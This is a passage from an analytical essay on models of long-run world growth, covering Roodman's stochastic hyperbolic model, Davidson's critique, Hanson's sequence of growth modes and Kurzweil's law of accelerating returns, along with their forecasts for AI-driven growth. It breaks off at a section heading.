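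Some of the growth among early farmers also came at the expense of neighbouring hunter-gatherers. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) models the two groups as separate populations that affect each other. The model reproduced most of the rise and fall in radiocarbon dates in Denmark, Japan and Iberia. A boom in farming sites can overstate total population growth if hunter-gatherers were disappearing at the same time.

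### The replies to Garfinkel

Christiano was inclined to accept that nobody knows the population of the year 1 well enough to show acceleration before 1500. But he disagreed about the implications, because growth between 1 and 1500 CE was unusually slow for a hyperbola, and discarding the figures for those centuries also removes some of the best evidence against a continuous acceleration. He thought that without good data, people should mostly return to whatever they found plausible beforehand.

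Christiano found continuous acceleration more plausible because it is simpler. A step-change model needs a growth rate for every era and a date for every change. Birchenall got a remarkably good fit with growth of 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since. With that many numbers to adjust, a model can fit well even if it is wrong. When Christiano fitted curves to simulations of noisy growth without sudden changes, two unrelated exponentials joined together often matched them well.

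Garfinkel answered that ten thousand years of economic history seemed too varied for one equation with a few constants. Most of the prominent economic historians he had read thought growth began to work differently around the industrial revolution. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was cheap, so inventors could profit from machines that used fuel in place of workers. Christiano replied that the more separate causes such accounts list, the harder it is to see why they all changed at once.

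Christiano and Garfinkel also weighed the evidence differently. Christiano expected growth to speed up once every few doublings of the economy, however long those doublings took. On that view, the five centuries after 1500 matter about as much as the 11,500 years before. He estimated that changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 made up perhaps a sixth of the evidence. Garfinkel was more interested in whether Kremer's theory could explain the industrial revolution. Only data from before the industrial revolution would help with that, because every theory of it already accounts for the faster growth that followed.

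Roodman objected that Garfinkel should have tested for any B above 0, and Garfinkel called this objection completely valid. Garfinkel had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the essay, because the radiocarbon graphs were too crude to reveal a smaller B. His range for B before 1700 went up to 0.5, which allows for slow acceleration.

Roodman also complained that Garfinkel had not said how much random variation he would expect if the hypothesis were true. Without that, an author could claim that any curve fits by attributing every mismatch to chance. Garfinkel accepted this too, and said that with accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700, he would want an estimate of B that was not significantly below 0.5. His own estimate is right at that limit, and it comes from figures he did not trust.

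Garfinkel's last concession, the most important one for forecasts, was that if growth has jumped twice in human history, a simple outside view should still put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

### The rise around industrialisation

None of the participants disputed that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. The rise appears even in figures chosen to hide it. The table combines the highest and lowest estimates for each date in the U.S. Census Bureau's summary to give the slowest and fastest growth in world population that those estimates allow.

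| Period | Slowest growth per year | Fastest growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1500 | 0.004% | 0.08% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.14% | 0.32% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.32% | 0.78% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.62% | 1.0% |

The estimates share sources, so the real uncertainty is larger than these ranges. But even if the world had only a quarter of McEvedy and Jones's 170 million people in the year 1, population growth up to 1500 would have averaged at most 0.17% a year, far below any estimate for the early twentieth century.

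The exact path of the rise is less certain. Population estimates for most of the world between 1500 and 1800 are largely guesswork, and Garfinkel recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Coal made little difference to world growth before the nineteenth century, so the increase after 1500 had other causes, such as new crops and wider trade. The population figures are too rough to show whether those causes and industrialisation produced one continuous acceleration or separate bursts of growth.

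## David Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

A burst of growth around industrialisation would not count against a long acceleration if bursts of that size often happened by chance. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model that helps judge this by estimating how much growth varies at random. He wrote a paper on it in June 2020, using data up to 2019, and posted the paper as a preprint in 2026. In his model, random shocks change the size of the economy, and its new size affects how fast it grows afterwards. The model gives a range of likely economic output for each date, which he could compare with the historical estimate.

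### Adding depreciation and chance

Roodman started from von Foerster's equation, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with gross world product as y. Output can only grow in this equation, so he added depreciation to allow for machines wearing out and people forgetting skills:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) + δ·y

A negative δ means a constant share of the economy's productive capacity disappears each year. This creates a threshold at y = (−δ/s)^(1/B). Above it, investment outweighs depreciation and output reaches infinity at a finite date, which Roodman calls an explosion. Below it, output shrinks towards zero.

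The last step adds chance:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dW is a random step, as likely to go up as down, and σ sets the size of the steps. Roodman borrowed this kind of equation from finance. He chose the square-root term for convenience, because it allows an exact formula for the probability of any later level of output, given the starting level and the number of years elapsed.

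In Roodman's model, random changes in output affect the singularity date more the earlier they occur. On his preferred estimates, and ignoring depreciation, an extra 10% of output in 10,000 BCE brings that date forward by nearly 500 years, compared with just over a year for the same increase in 2019. Histories that start from the same point can therefore reach the singularity at very different times. By his formula, about a quarter reach it before the year 1, and about one in seven still haven't by 5000 CE.

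### Fitting the model

Roodman's series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, at 1990 prices, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. His early population figures come mostly from McEvedy and Jones's atlas and share its weaknesses, so he gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

Roodman fitted the model by maximum likelihood, which searches for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole series most probable. For any trial values, the model uses each figure in the series to calculate a probability for the next. The formula includes the number of years between figures, so it works for a gap of 5,000 years as well as one of nine.

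Roodman tested his method on simulated histories in which the true value of B was 0.552. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for estimates made by Kremer's method. The test favored his method because his own model generated the histories, but it shows how precise estimates can be with so few data points.

### Why standard models give steady growth

Roodman also argued that his equation is closer to mainstream economics than its infinities suggest. In the growth model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, labour, capital and technology together produce output. People consume most of the output and invest the rest in capital. The model doesn't determine how fast labour and technology grow, so economists assume constant rates, such as 1% a year for technology. Output then settles into steady growth because of those assumed rates.

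However, richer societies spend more on research, and for most of history more food meant more people. Roodman therefore assumed that output increases every input, including technology. In his simplest example, output equals technology multiplied by the quantity of all other inputs. In each generation, technology and the quantity of other inputs each grow by an amount equal to output. The table extends his example by one generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

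| Generation | Technology | Other inputs | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without better technology, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With it, output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

In the full version, which includes depreciation, steady growth requires an exact balance between the exponents. Otherwise growth accelerates without limit or gives way to decay. Roodman simulated an economy that began with plenty of labour and 0.03117 units of everything else, and it exploded around 1800. When he started it with 0.03107 units, it never took off.

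As in Kremer's model, growth can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. With the values Roodman chose for his simulation, the economy is unstable unless each doubling of technology cuts the amount that a given level of research spending adds to technology by a factor of at least 512. He estimated a factor of about 8 for the United States between 1930 and 2015.

Roodman is right that Solow's model assumes the steady growth it produces, but his alternative assumes that greater output still leads to more people.

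### The estimates

The table gives Roodman's results for four versions of the data. The median explosion year is the year by which world output has reached infinity in half of the simulations starting from 2019.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Chance of no explosion after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 5 × 10^−139 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 × 10^−44 |
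| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4 × 10^−154 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 × 10^−70 |

Roodman mildly preferred the last version. It leaves out the time before people had language, when innovations could hardly spread as they do now. It also leaves out most yearly figures, because recessions and recoveries could make B look too low. B's standard error of 0.05 gives a 95% range of about 0.46 to 0.65, which excludes both exponential growth (B = 0) and the value of 1 in Kremer's simple model. The 95% range for the explosion year is 2031 to 2063, centered on 2047.

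Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the predicted date of the explosion. The median moved to 2050 when Roodman divided the earliest figures by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, and to 2043 when he multiplied them instead. Recent figures matter much more. With data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, so adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later.

The model also gives conflicting dates for different measures of the same economy. The median explosion date is 2175 for population and 2028 for output per person. Output is population multiplied by output per person, so it can't remain finite until its own median date of 2047 if output per person becomes infinite in 2028. Roodman considered the model less suitable for population and output per person than for output, and it fits output per person badly. When the model fitted to output per person starts from 10,000 BCE,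 its median explosion date is before 6600 BCE.

### What a probability of 10^−69 means

In Roodman's preferred version, the chance that the world economy never explodes is about 10^−69. The figure is this small because the model's economy can avoid an explosion only if shocks push output below the threshold where depreciation would shrink the economy. He estimates this threshold at $69 million a year, about a millionth of output in 2019 and roughly what 170,000 people would produce at subsistence level.

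The equation cannot produce futures in which growth settles at 2% a year or output levels off. The model's probability of no explosion is therefore the chance of one extreme kind of collapse, assuming the equation holds forever. Someone who is 99% sure of the equation must still allow up to a 1% chance of no explosion, which is about 10^67 times the model's figure. Roodman notes that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

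Even within the model, nobody could measure the probability of a future without an explosion. Its standard error is 48 times the estimate. The probability depends on the rate of depreciation, which Roodman put at 0.003% a year with a standard error almost four times as large. Doubling that rate would make such a future about 14 million times as likely, and with no depreciation the probability would be exactly zero.

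When Roodman instead fitted the same model to all the data since 1 million BCE and started the simulations at that date, it gave a 98% chance that world output would never take off. He suggested that either humanity was very lucky or, more plausibly, the model leaves out too much. One omission is the Malthusian process that kept income and population in balance for most of history.

### Output in 1820 and since 1990

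Actual world output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the simulated histories spread widely and Roodman had already fitted the model to the whole historical series.

For a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to data before a given date and then predicted output at that date. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he refitted the model to include the earlier high values. If the model were correct, three such high values in a row would appear somewhere among the 14 dates he tested only about 1% of the time. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. At the last four dates, from 1990 to 2019, output was low relative to the predictions.

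The next table shows the same pattern in growth rates. The middle column gives the growth rate that the preferred version, without shocks, implies at the start of each period.

| Period | Growth per year in the model | Growth per year in Roodman's series |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1600 | 0.32% | 0.25% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
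| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Growth was well above the model's predictions for much of the industrial era and has since fallen below them. By 2019 the model implied growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate.

The model also makes recent growth look less unusual than it was, because its random shocks get larger relative to output as the economy grows. Under the preferred estimates, a typical yearly shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and 10% in 2019, but yearly growth in Roodman's series has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. Roodman warned that the model's convenient square-root term might misjudge how random history was, and it clearly overstates the randomness of recent decades.

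### Why the errors matter

Roodman had complained that Garfinkel's essay did not say how much random variation to expect, and the same objection applies to any fitted curve. Suppose the data are

y = f(t) + e

where f(t) is the curve and e is the error. As Roodman pointed out, f could be an S-curve or even the Manhattan skyline, and e would make up the difference. The claim becomes testable only when the author says how the errors should behave. Usually they should average zero, and one error should not help to predict the next. If an S-curve levels off in 1950 but population keeps rising, every later error is positive, so the curve has failed even if it runs close to most of the data.

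One curve can therefore be worse than another with the same average error. Suppose two curves are each off by 10% at eight dates. The first is too high at some dates and too low at others, in no particular order, while the second is too low at the first four dates and too high at the last four. The second curve doesn't capture a change in how the quantity grows, and if extended, it is likely to remain too high.

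Roodman's model fails this test too. In the preferred version, the percentiles of the observations are spread evenly enough, but neighbouring percentiles are too similar to be plausibly due to chance (p = 0.007). With yearly data after 1950, the model fails both parts of the test. Roodman thought the preferred version might pass the first part only because it has fewer observations.

Roodman also compared his model with exponential growth and found that the data strongly favour his model. But the exponential model he used has one underlying growth rate for the last 12,000 years, which few people would defend, so the result doesn't count against Garfinkel's one-off transition. To compare the two, someone would have to give Garfinkel's idea an error model as explicit as Roodman's, and the early data might still be too poor to distinguish them.

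### Explosion or collapse

Roodman expects output to stay finite because of limits that the equation ignores, possibly including the natural environment. In another simulation, he added a stock of natural resources that sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. The extra resources brought the take-off forward by about 1,000 years, but the take-off then exhausted them and output crashed to zero. He hoped this was unrealistic, partly because people in the simulation never change their behaviour as resources run out. The simulation still shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting endless growth.

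Roodman concluded that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, and that it could be very large without being infinite. He also took the pattern as a sign that human development is unstable, so output might soar, plunge or do one after the other. The evidence supports this much weaker claim better than it supports a date of 2047. The simulations show that the same feedback can produce growth or collapse, but not which is more likely, because Roodman chose the rate of depletion for illustration.

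### Davidson's assessment

Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson examined the model while studying whether world output could grow by 30% a year or more before 2100. At 30% a year, the economy would double every two to three years. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of reaching that growth rate by 2043. Davidson thought this date was much too early, even for a forecast based only on past growth.

His first reason was that the model starts from the wrong growth rate. It infers growth from the size of the economy and therefore predicted about 7% for 2020, when the recent average was about 3.5% for the world and 2% for the richest countries. The effect on the date follows from the hyperbolic equation. If g is the growth rate, then g = s·y^B, and differentiating gives dg/dt = B·g². Growth therefore takes

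(1/g₀ − 1/g₁)/B

years to rise from g₀ to g₁. The table applies this formula with B = 0.55 and compares it with the dates from Davidson's simulations, which include shocks.

| Growth in 2020 | 30% growth by the formula | Davidson's median |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the model's own figure) | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2105 | 2110 to 2140 |

Halving the starting growth rate more than doubles the wait, because the slowest part of the acceleration is then still to come. Davidson accepted that these changes might overcorrect if recent growth was unusually slow, but would still give the adjusted forecasts more weight than the original. Growth since then supports that judgment. Without shocks, the model implies growth of about 10% in 2026, whereas the International Monetary Fund's July forecast was 3.0%.

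Davidson's second reason was his view that higher output stopped leading to more people in about 1880, when birth rates began to fall. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that this change can explain why growth accelerated for thousands of years and then held steady in the richest countries. He therefore preferred models in which technology improves steadily because the number of researchers grows steadily, and in which economic growth slows if population stops rising.

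Advanced AI could restore the feedback if greater output paid for more AI systems and these produced more ideas. Davidson would then trust Roodman's model more. But the model is unsuitable for predicting when such AI will arrive, because its forecast assumes the feedback is already working. Even after it arrives, growth might accelerate at a very different rate, since people can copy an AI system far faster than they can raise a child.

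Davidson concluded that the model is useful for showing that growth could speed up dramatically, but of little use for predicting when. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* uses the model to estimate dates for "transformative AI" as a matter of curiosity, but likewise advises against relying on them. It still describes the model as a useful reply to people who say such a change would be unprecedented.

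## Robin Hanson's sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, divides the history of world output into growth modes, long periods of growth at a roughly constant rate, separated by transitions to much faster growth. Hanson treats the rise of farming and of industry as the main events in this history, while Roodman's curve treats them as small deviations from one long acceleration. Growth within a mode is exponential, so it does not indicate that a faster mode is coming. Hanson's forecast therefore depends on comparing modes, and human history has only three: hunting, farming and industry.

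Roodman credits Hanson with being the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. Hanson's May 2000 draft uses 54 estimates of world output, mostly from De Long's series, and shares that series' weaknesses. Hanson had only two population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE: about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The claim of steady growth during the hunting mode rests on those two figures and the estimate for 10,000 BCE.

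### Two ways to join the modes

Hanson's first model was a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate. The faster ones start out tiny and eventually overtake the slower ones. He needed four components because three fitted visibly worse. The extra component doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson found it hard to interpret and suspected it was there only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough.

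He then tried a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another, called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the older component, y is the newer one, and a controls how suddenly y takes over from x. The growth rate of Y is an average of the growth rates of x and y, weighted by x^a and y^a. When y is 100 times as large as x, Hanson's estimate of a for the change from hunting to farming, 2.4, gives y over 99.99% of the weight, so the economy grows at almost exactly y's growth rate. His estimate for the change from farming to industry, 0.094, gives y only 61% of the weight.

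Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Output multiplied by | Doubling time, substitution formula | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 420 | 224,000 years | 480 |
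| Farming | 860 years | 180 | 909 years | 190 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 9 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | over 79 by 2000 | 6.3 years | over 580 by 2000 |

Hanson preferred the substitution formula, in which growth eventually reaches 11.6% a year, doubling world output every 6.3 years. World output has never grown nearly that fast. In this formula the industrial component overtakes the older one only in 2020, so growth in 2000 was still less than halfway to its final rate.

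Growth since then has matched neither version. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the simple sum implies growth by a factor of about 2.4 and the substitution formula by a factor of about 2.7. For 2026, the substitution formula gives growth of 5.9%, almost twice the International Monetary Fund's forecast. The error also affects Hanson's estimate of the next mode's speed, which he calculated from the 6.3-year doubling time.

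### A doubling time measured in weeks

Output doubled 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and it doubles 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next mode is 246 times faster than industry, output will double every 9 days, and if it is 144 times faster, every 16 days. Doubling every 16 days would multiply output nearly eight million-fold in a year.

Hanson took a third ratio from biology. The brain size of the largest-brained animals doubled roughly every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, about 152 times more slowly than the hunting economy. By that ratio, the economy would double every 15 days in the next growth mode. He wrote that the three results together suggested "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

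The simple sum fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but its results are much less precise.

| Ratio that repeats | Next doubling time, substitution formula | Next doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 15 days | 37 days |
| Hunting to farming | 9 days | 20 days |
| Farming to industry | 16 days | – |
| Farming to the unnamed mode | – | 1 year |
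| The unnamed mode to industry | – | 4 years |

The forecast depends most on whether the 58-year component counts as a real growth mode. If it does, the two recent speed-ups were only 15-fold and 4-fold, and one would expect output to double every one to four years.

The agreement between the three ratios also depended on which prehistoric population figures Hanson used. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a message to an online mailing list, quotes an earlier fit in which the hunting mode doubled every 130,000 years and the mode before it doubled every 1.4 million years. In that fit, hunting grew only about ten times faster than the previous mode, and repeating that ratio gives the next mode a doubling time of seven months.

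Hanson is more cautious in his final abstract than in his calculation, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within the next century.

### Dating the next transition

Hanson estimated when the next mode would arrive by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In the substitution version, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had already passed both figures by 2000, so this assumption put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Assuming instead that industry would last 16 doublings, as the growth of brain size did, moved the transition to 2072.

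Hanson also counted only the doublings of the industrial component after 2020, when it becomes the largest, and got 2067, 2075 or 2120. The simple sum gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. The ten dates span two centuries, and three had passed before he wrote.

As a check, Hanson refitted both versions to data up to 1900 only. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The substitution formula predicted only 22-fold, because it put the industrial takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, so he concluded that his method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

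The 35-fold prediction is impressive, but industry was already growing by 1900, so the check shows only that the method can extend a mode that has begun. A forecaster using Hanson's rules in 1500 would have had to predict industry from hunting and farming alone. Assuming that farming would last as many doublings as hunting, the forecaster would have expected it to end in about 3200 and output to start doubling every 3.7 years. Even in the 1960s, the decade of fastest growth, output grew at a rate that would double it in about 14 years. The forecaster would have correctly expected a huge speed-up, which nobody could have predicted by extending the farming trend, but would have dated it more than a thousand years too late.

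Hanson's forecast is also hard to check in advance. In his illustration, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% (from 5% to 5.3%, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In 2040, however, the new mode's effect is below 0.4%, so ordinary growth that year would be no evidence against a transition in 2041.

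Some part of the economy should already be growing at the next mode's rate. Hanson noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He therefore suggested, tentatively, that networks of scientific specialists made the industrial mode different. His candidate for the next mode was computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years. That is far faster than the economy but far slower than the fortnightly doubling expected of the next mode.

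### What two transitions can establish

Human history provides only two ratios between the doubling times of successive growth modes, 246 and 144. Although these are similar, two ratios are very little evidence of how much a third might vary. If the logarithms of such ratios follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years. The upper end is longer than Hanson's estimate for industry, so the two ratios don't rule out a slowdown.

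Adding the ratio for brains narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from data on animal brains, which Hanson admitted do not translate directly into world output. The calculation also treats the doubling times as exact. The hunting figure in particular is doubtful, because the radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado imply far faster growth among foragers.

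Hanson also chose the modes after seeing the data. The simple sum of four exponentials has eight parameters, a starting level and a growth rate for each. The substitution version also has eight, with six for its three exponentials and two for the transitions. He compared these with a three-parameter hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. Five extra parameters would improve almost any fit, and Hanson gave no error model for judging how much of the improvement is real.

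In his note on economic growth, Karnofsky saw no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed, but he thought Hanson's extrapolation was a reasonable best guess if they do follow one.

### Why repeated steps lead to a singularity

Roodman points out that repeating Hanson's step indefinitely produces a singularity, even though every mode is exponential. If the industrial era lasts 150 years and each later era is 144 times shorter than the one before, the next era lasts about a year, and all the eras after it fit into a few more days.

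The steps also imply a value for the scale exponent, B. If output grows by a factor F during a mode and the growth rate then jumps by a factor r, a hyperbola through the same points has

B = log r / log F

Output grew 480-fold in the hunting mode before growth became 246 times faster, which gives a B of 0.89. It grew 190-fold in the farming mode before growth became 144 times faster, which gives 0.94. Both values are closer to the 1 in Kremer's simple model than to Roodman's 0.55. If the jumps continue, then, replacing smooth acceleration with growth modes does not make the long-run forecast less dramatic.

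Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series of growth modes and asked only whether there might be one more. Even a slow next mode, in which the economy doubled every two years for twenty doublings, would end after 40 years. He expected growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of that.

A theory of why modes change would help to show whether another jump is likely. Roodman notes that, under the simple sum, the growth behind every economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Taken literally, this is absurd, because world output in 2000 was worth about 92 billion subsistence incomes, and halving it for every 15 years going back from 2000 reduces the industrial economy to one person's subsistence by about 1450.

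Hanson offered a better explanation, that a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people in a larger economy might make more attempts to find a new mode. Under both ideas, faster growth depends on size, much as it does in Kremer's model, but neither shows where the next threshold lies or whether there is one.

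### Industrialisation as a single transition

Most economists who model the industrial revolution describe a single shift from one way of producing things to another. In a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, the older method needs land, which is in fixed supply, and the newer one needs only labour and capital. Once technology improves enough, firms adopt the newer method and growth rises to a new steady rate. Oded Galor and David Weil's model adds education and family size. Roodman describes it as perhaps the most comprehensive of these models, because it can explain the long stagnation of incomes, the industrial revolution and the later fall in birth rates.

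An economy can escape its dependence on land only once, and parents can switch from large families to small ones only once unless they switch back, so neither change means that a third stage must follow. Growth might jump again if a new technology later removes a different limit, such as the supply of human workers. But the size and date of that jump would depend on the technology, and the 144-fold speed-up from farming to industry would be a poor guide to either.

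The single-transition reading explains industrialisation without assuming that history repeats itself, so it is the safer interpretation of one well-documented jump, but it doesn't show that another jump is unlikely. Davidson argues that people who distrust every detailed model of growth should still give some probability to explosive growth, because growth rates have risen greatly before.

The probability of a new growth mode depends on whether modes have a typical length. By Hanson's recent round numbers, the world economy has doubled about 23 times since the hunting mode began and has changed mode twice. If a change is equally likely at every doubling, the chance is about 9% each time. At 20 years per doubling, the probability of a new mode within a century is a little over a third. Hanson's more confident forecast requires modes to end after a fairly regular number of doublings, and he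 has only two completed human modes to support that.

### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson first suggested in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) that the economy might enter a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), published the same month, he approached the question through investment. People's impatience to consume limits investment in the slow mode, while only the world's wealth limits it in the fast mode. He estimated in that paper that the change to fast growth was about a century and a half away.

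In his 2026 blog post *How Far Will We Fall?*, Hanson now gives industry a doubling time of about 20 years and starts the sequence with the growth of genomes. The last column of the table shows 20 years divided by each speed-up.

| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes | 400 million years | 10 | – | – |
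| Brains | 35 million years | 14 | 11 | 21 months |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 8 | 140 | 7 weeks |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | 8 | 250 | 4 weeks |
| Industry | 20 years | 7 so far | 50 | 5 months |

Hanson expects the economy to double every month or less in the next growth mode, but only one of the four speed-ups implies a doubling time that short. The most recent and best-documented speed-up implies a doubling time of five months. If the industrial mode lasts for 8, 10 or 14 doublings, it will end in about 2046, 2086 or 2170, so most but not all of these dates fit his forecast of a new mode in roughly the next century.

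Hanson suggests that digital minds could bring about the next growth mode. These might be AI systems or "ems", his term for software copies of individual human brains. But other trends he follows point to slower change. In 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Hanson likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated, which was still very small. Erdil, who disagreed with this method, said it puts full automation centuries away.

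Hanson no longer expects the next mode to follow directly from industry. He argues that modern societies have weakened the competition that once kept their cultures well adapted, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. As population shrinks, he expects innovation to fall even faster. Groups such as the Amish, who have doubled in number about every 20 years for over a century, may then replace today's majority, and people would live in many ways as they did in the farming era. Industry would have to rise again before the next mode could begin.

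AI that could do almost all human jobs might prevent this decline if it came soon enough and governments let it develop freely, but Hanson thinks they probably won't. His precedents for a reversal are short-lived bursts of industry-like growth in ancient Greece and Song China, and early settlers in the Levant who gave up village life. These were local, and in his world series no dominant mode gives way to a slower one. He bases his prediction of a fall on a theory about how cultures decay, which he trusts more than the trend he first described in 1998.

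## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Hanson added animal brains to his growth modes to get a third ratio. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil went much further and put the origin of life, the first stone tools and the personal computer on a single curve, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. He forecasts that AI will be able to do everything a person can by 2029, and that a transformation of human life he calls the Singularity will come in 2045.

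### S-curves joined end to end

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from a feedback loop in which each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces tools that the next stage uses. DNA allowed organisms to keep the results of evolutionary experiments, and engineers use today's computers to design better ones. This is close to Ogburn's argument about the stock of inventions. Kurzweil adds that as a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on improving it.

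Any single technology follows an S-curve. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 engineers would run out of ways to shrink the parts of a flat computer chip. He thought they would then switch to another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, which would begin a new S-curve as the old one flattened. He calls such a switch a paradigm shift.

If each technology improves performance 1,000-fold before it stalls, and a new one takes over every 20 years, performance doubles every two years on average, even though every technology levels off. That pace continues only if each replacement arrives on time and has as much room to improve as the last one.

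Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 20,460 years, while assuming the rate rises smoothly gives about 14,800.

A rate of progress that doubles every ten years is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil thinks the doubling time is also shrinking, which he calls "double" exponential growth. To explain this for computers, he assumed that knowledge of how to build them, W, grows in proportion to computing power and to spending on computing, N. Since power in turn depends on knowledge,

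dW/dt = c·N·W

where c is a constant. With constant spending, W grows exponentially. With exponentially growing spending, W grows as a double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil printed is a slower curve, with t² in the exponent, but his equations do lead to the result he wanted.) The extra acceleration therefore comes from spending that he assumed would keep growing exponentially, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

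In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. This is different from a date when a formula reaches infinity, since a double exponential stays finite at every date.

### A century of computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises from 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 to 2.5 billion in 2000, an average doubling time of about 2.1 years.

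The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends were a game of connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, that adding more machines only made the trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some device from about 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, because anyone can look up a machine's price and speed, and no choice of machines could hide a rise of more than a hundred trillion-fold. However, the choice of machines could still affect whether the doubling time seems to be shrinking.

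Computing kept improving exponentially, but the yearly doubling of the 1990s did not continue, let alone speed up. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, working 200 times a second. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in late 2022, does about 83 trillion standard calculations per second. Per $1,000, that is nearly 400 times less than he forecast, or about 50 times less if the card uses the faster, less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks. Measured from his figure for 2000, computing per dollar doubled every 16 to 19 months.

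### The milestone chart

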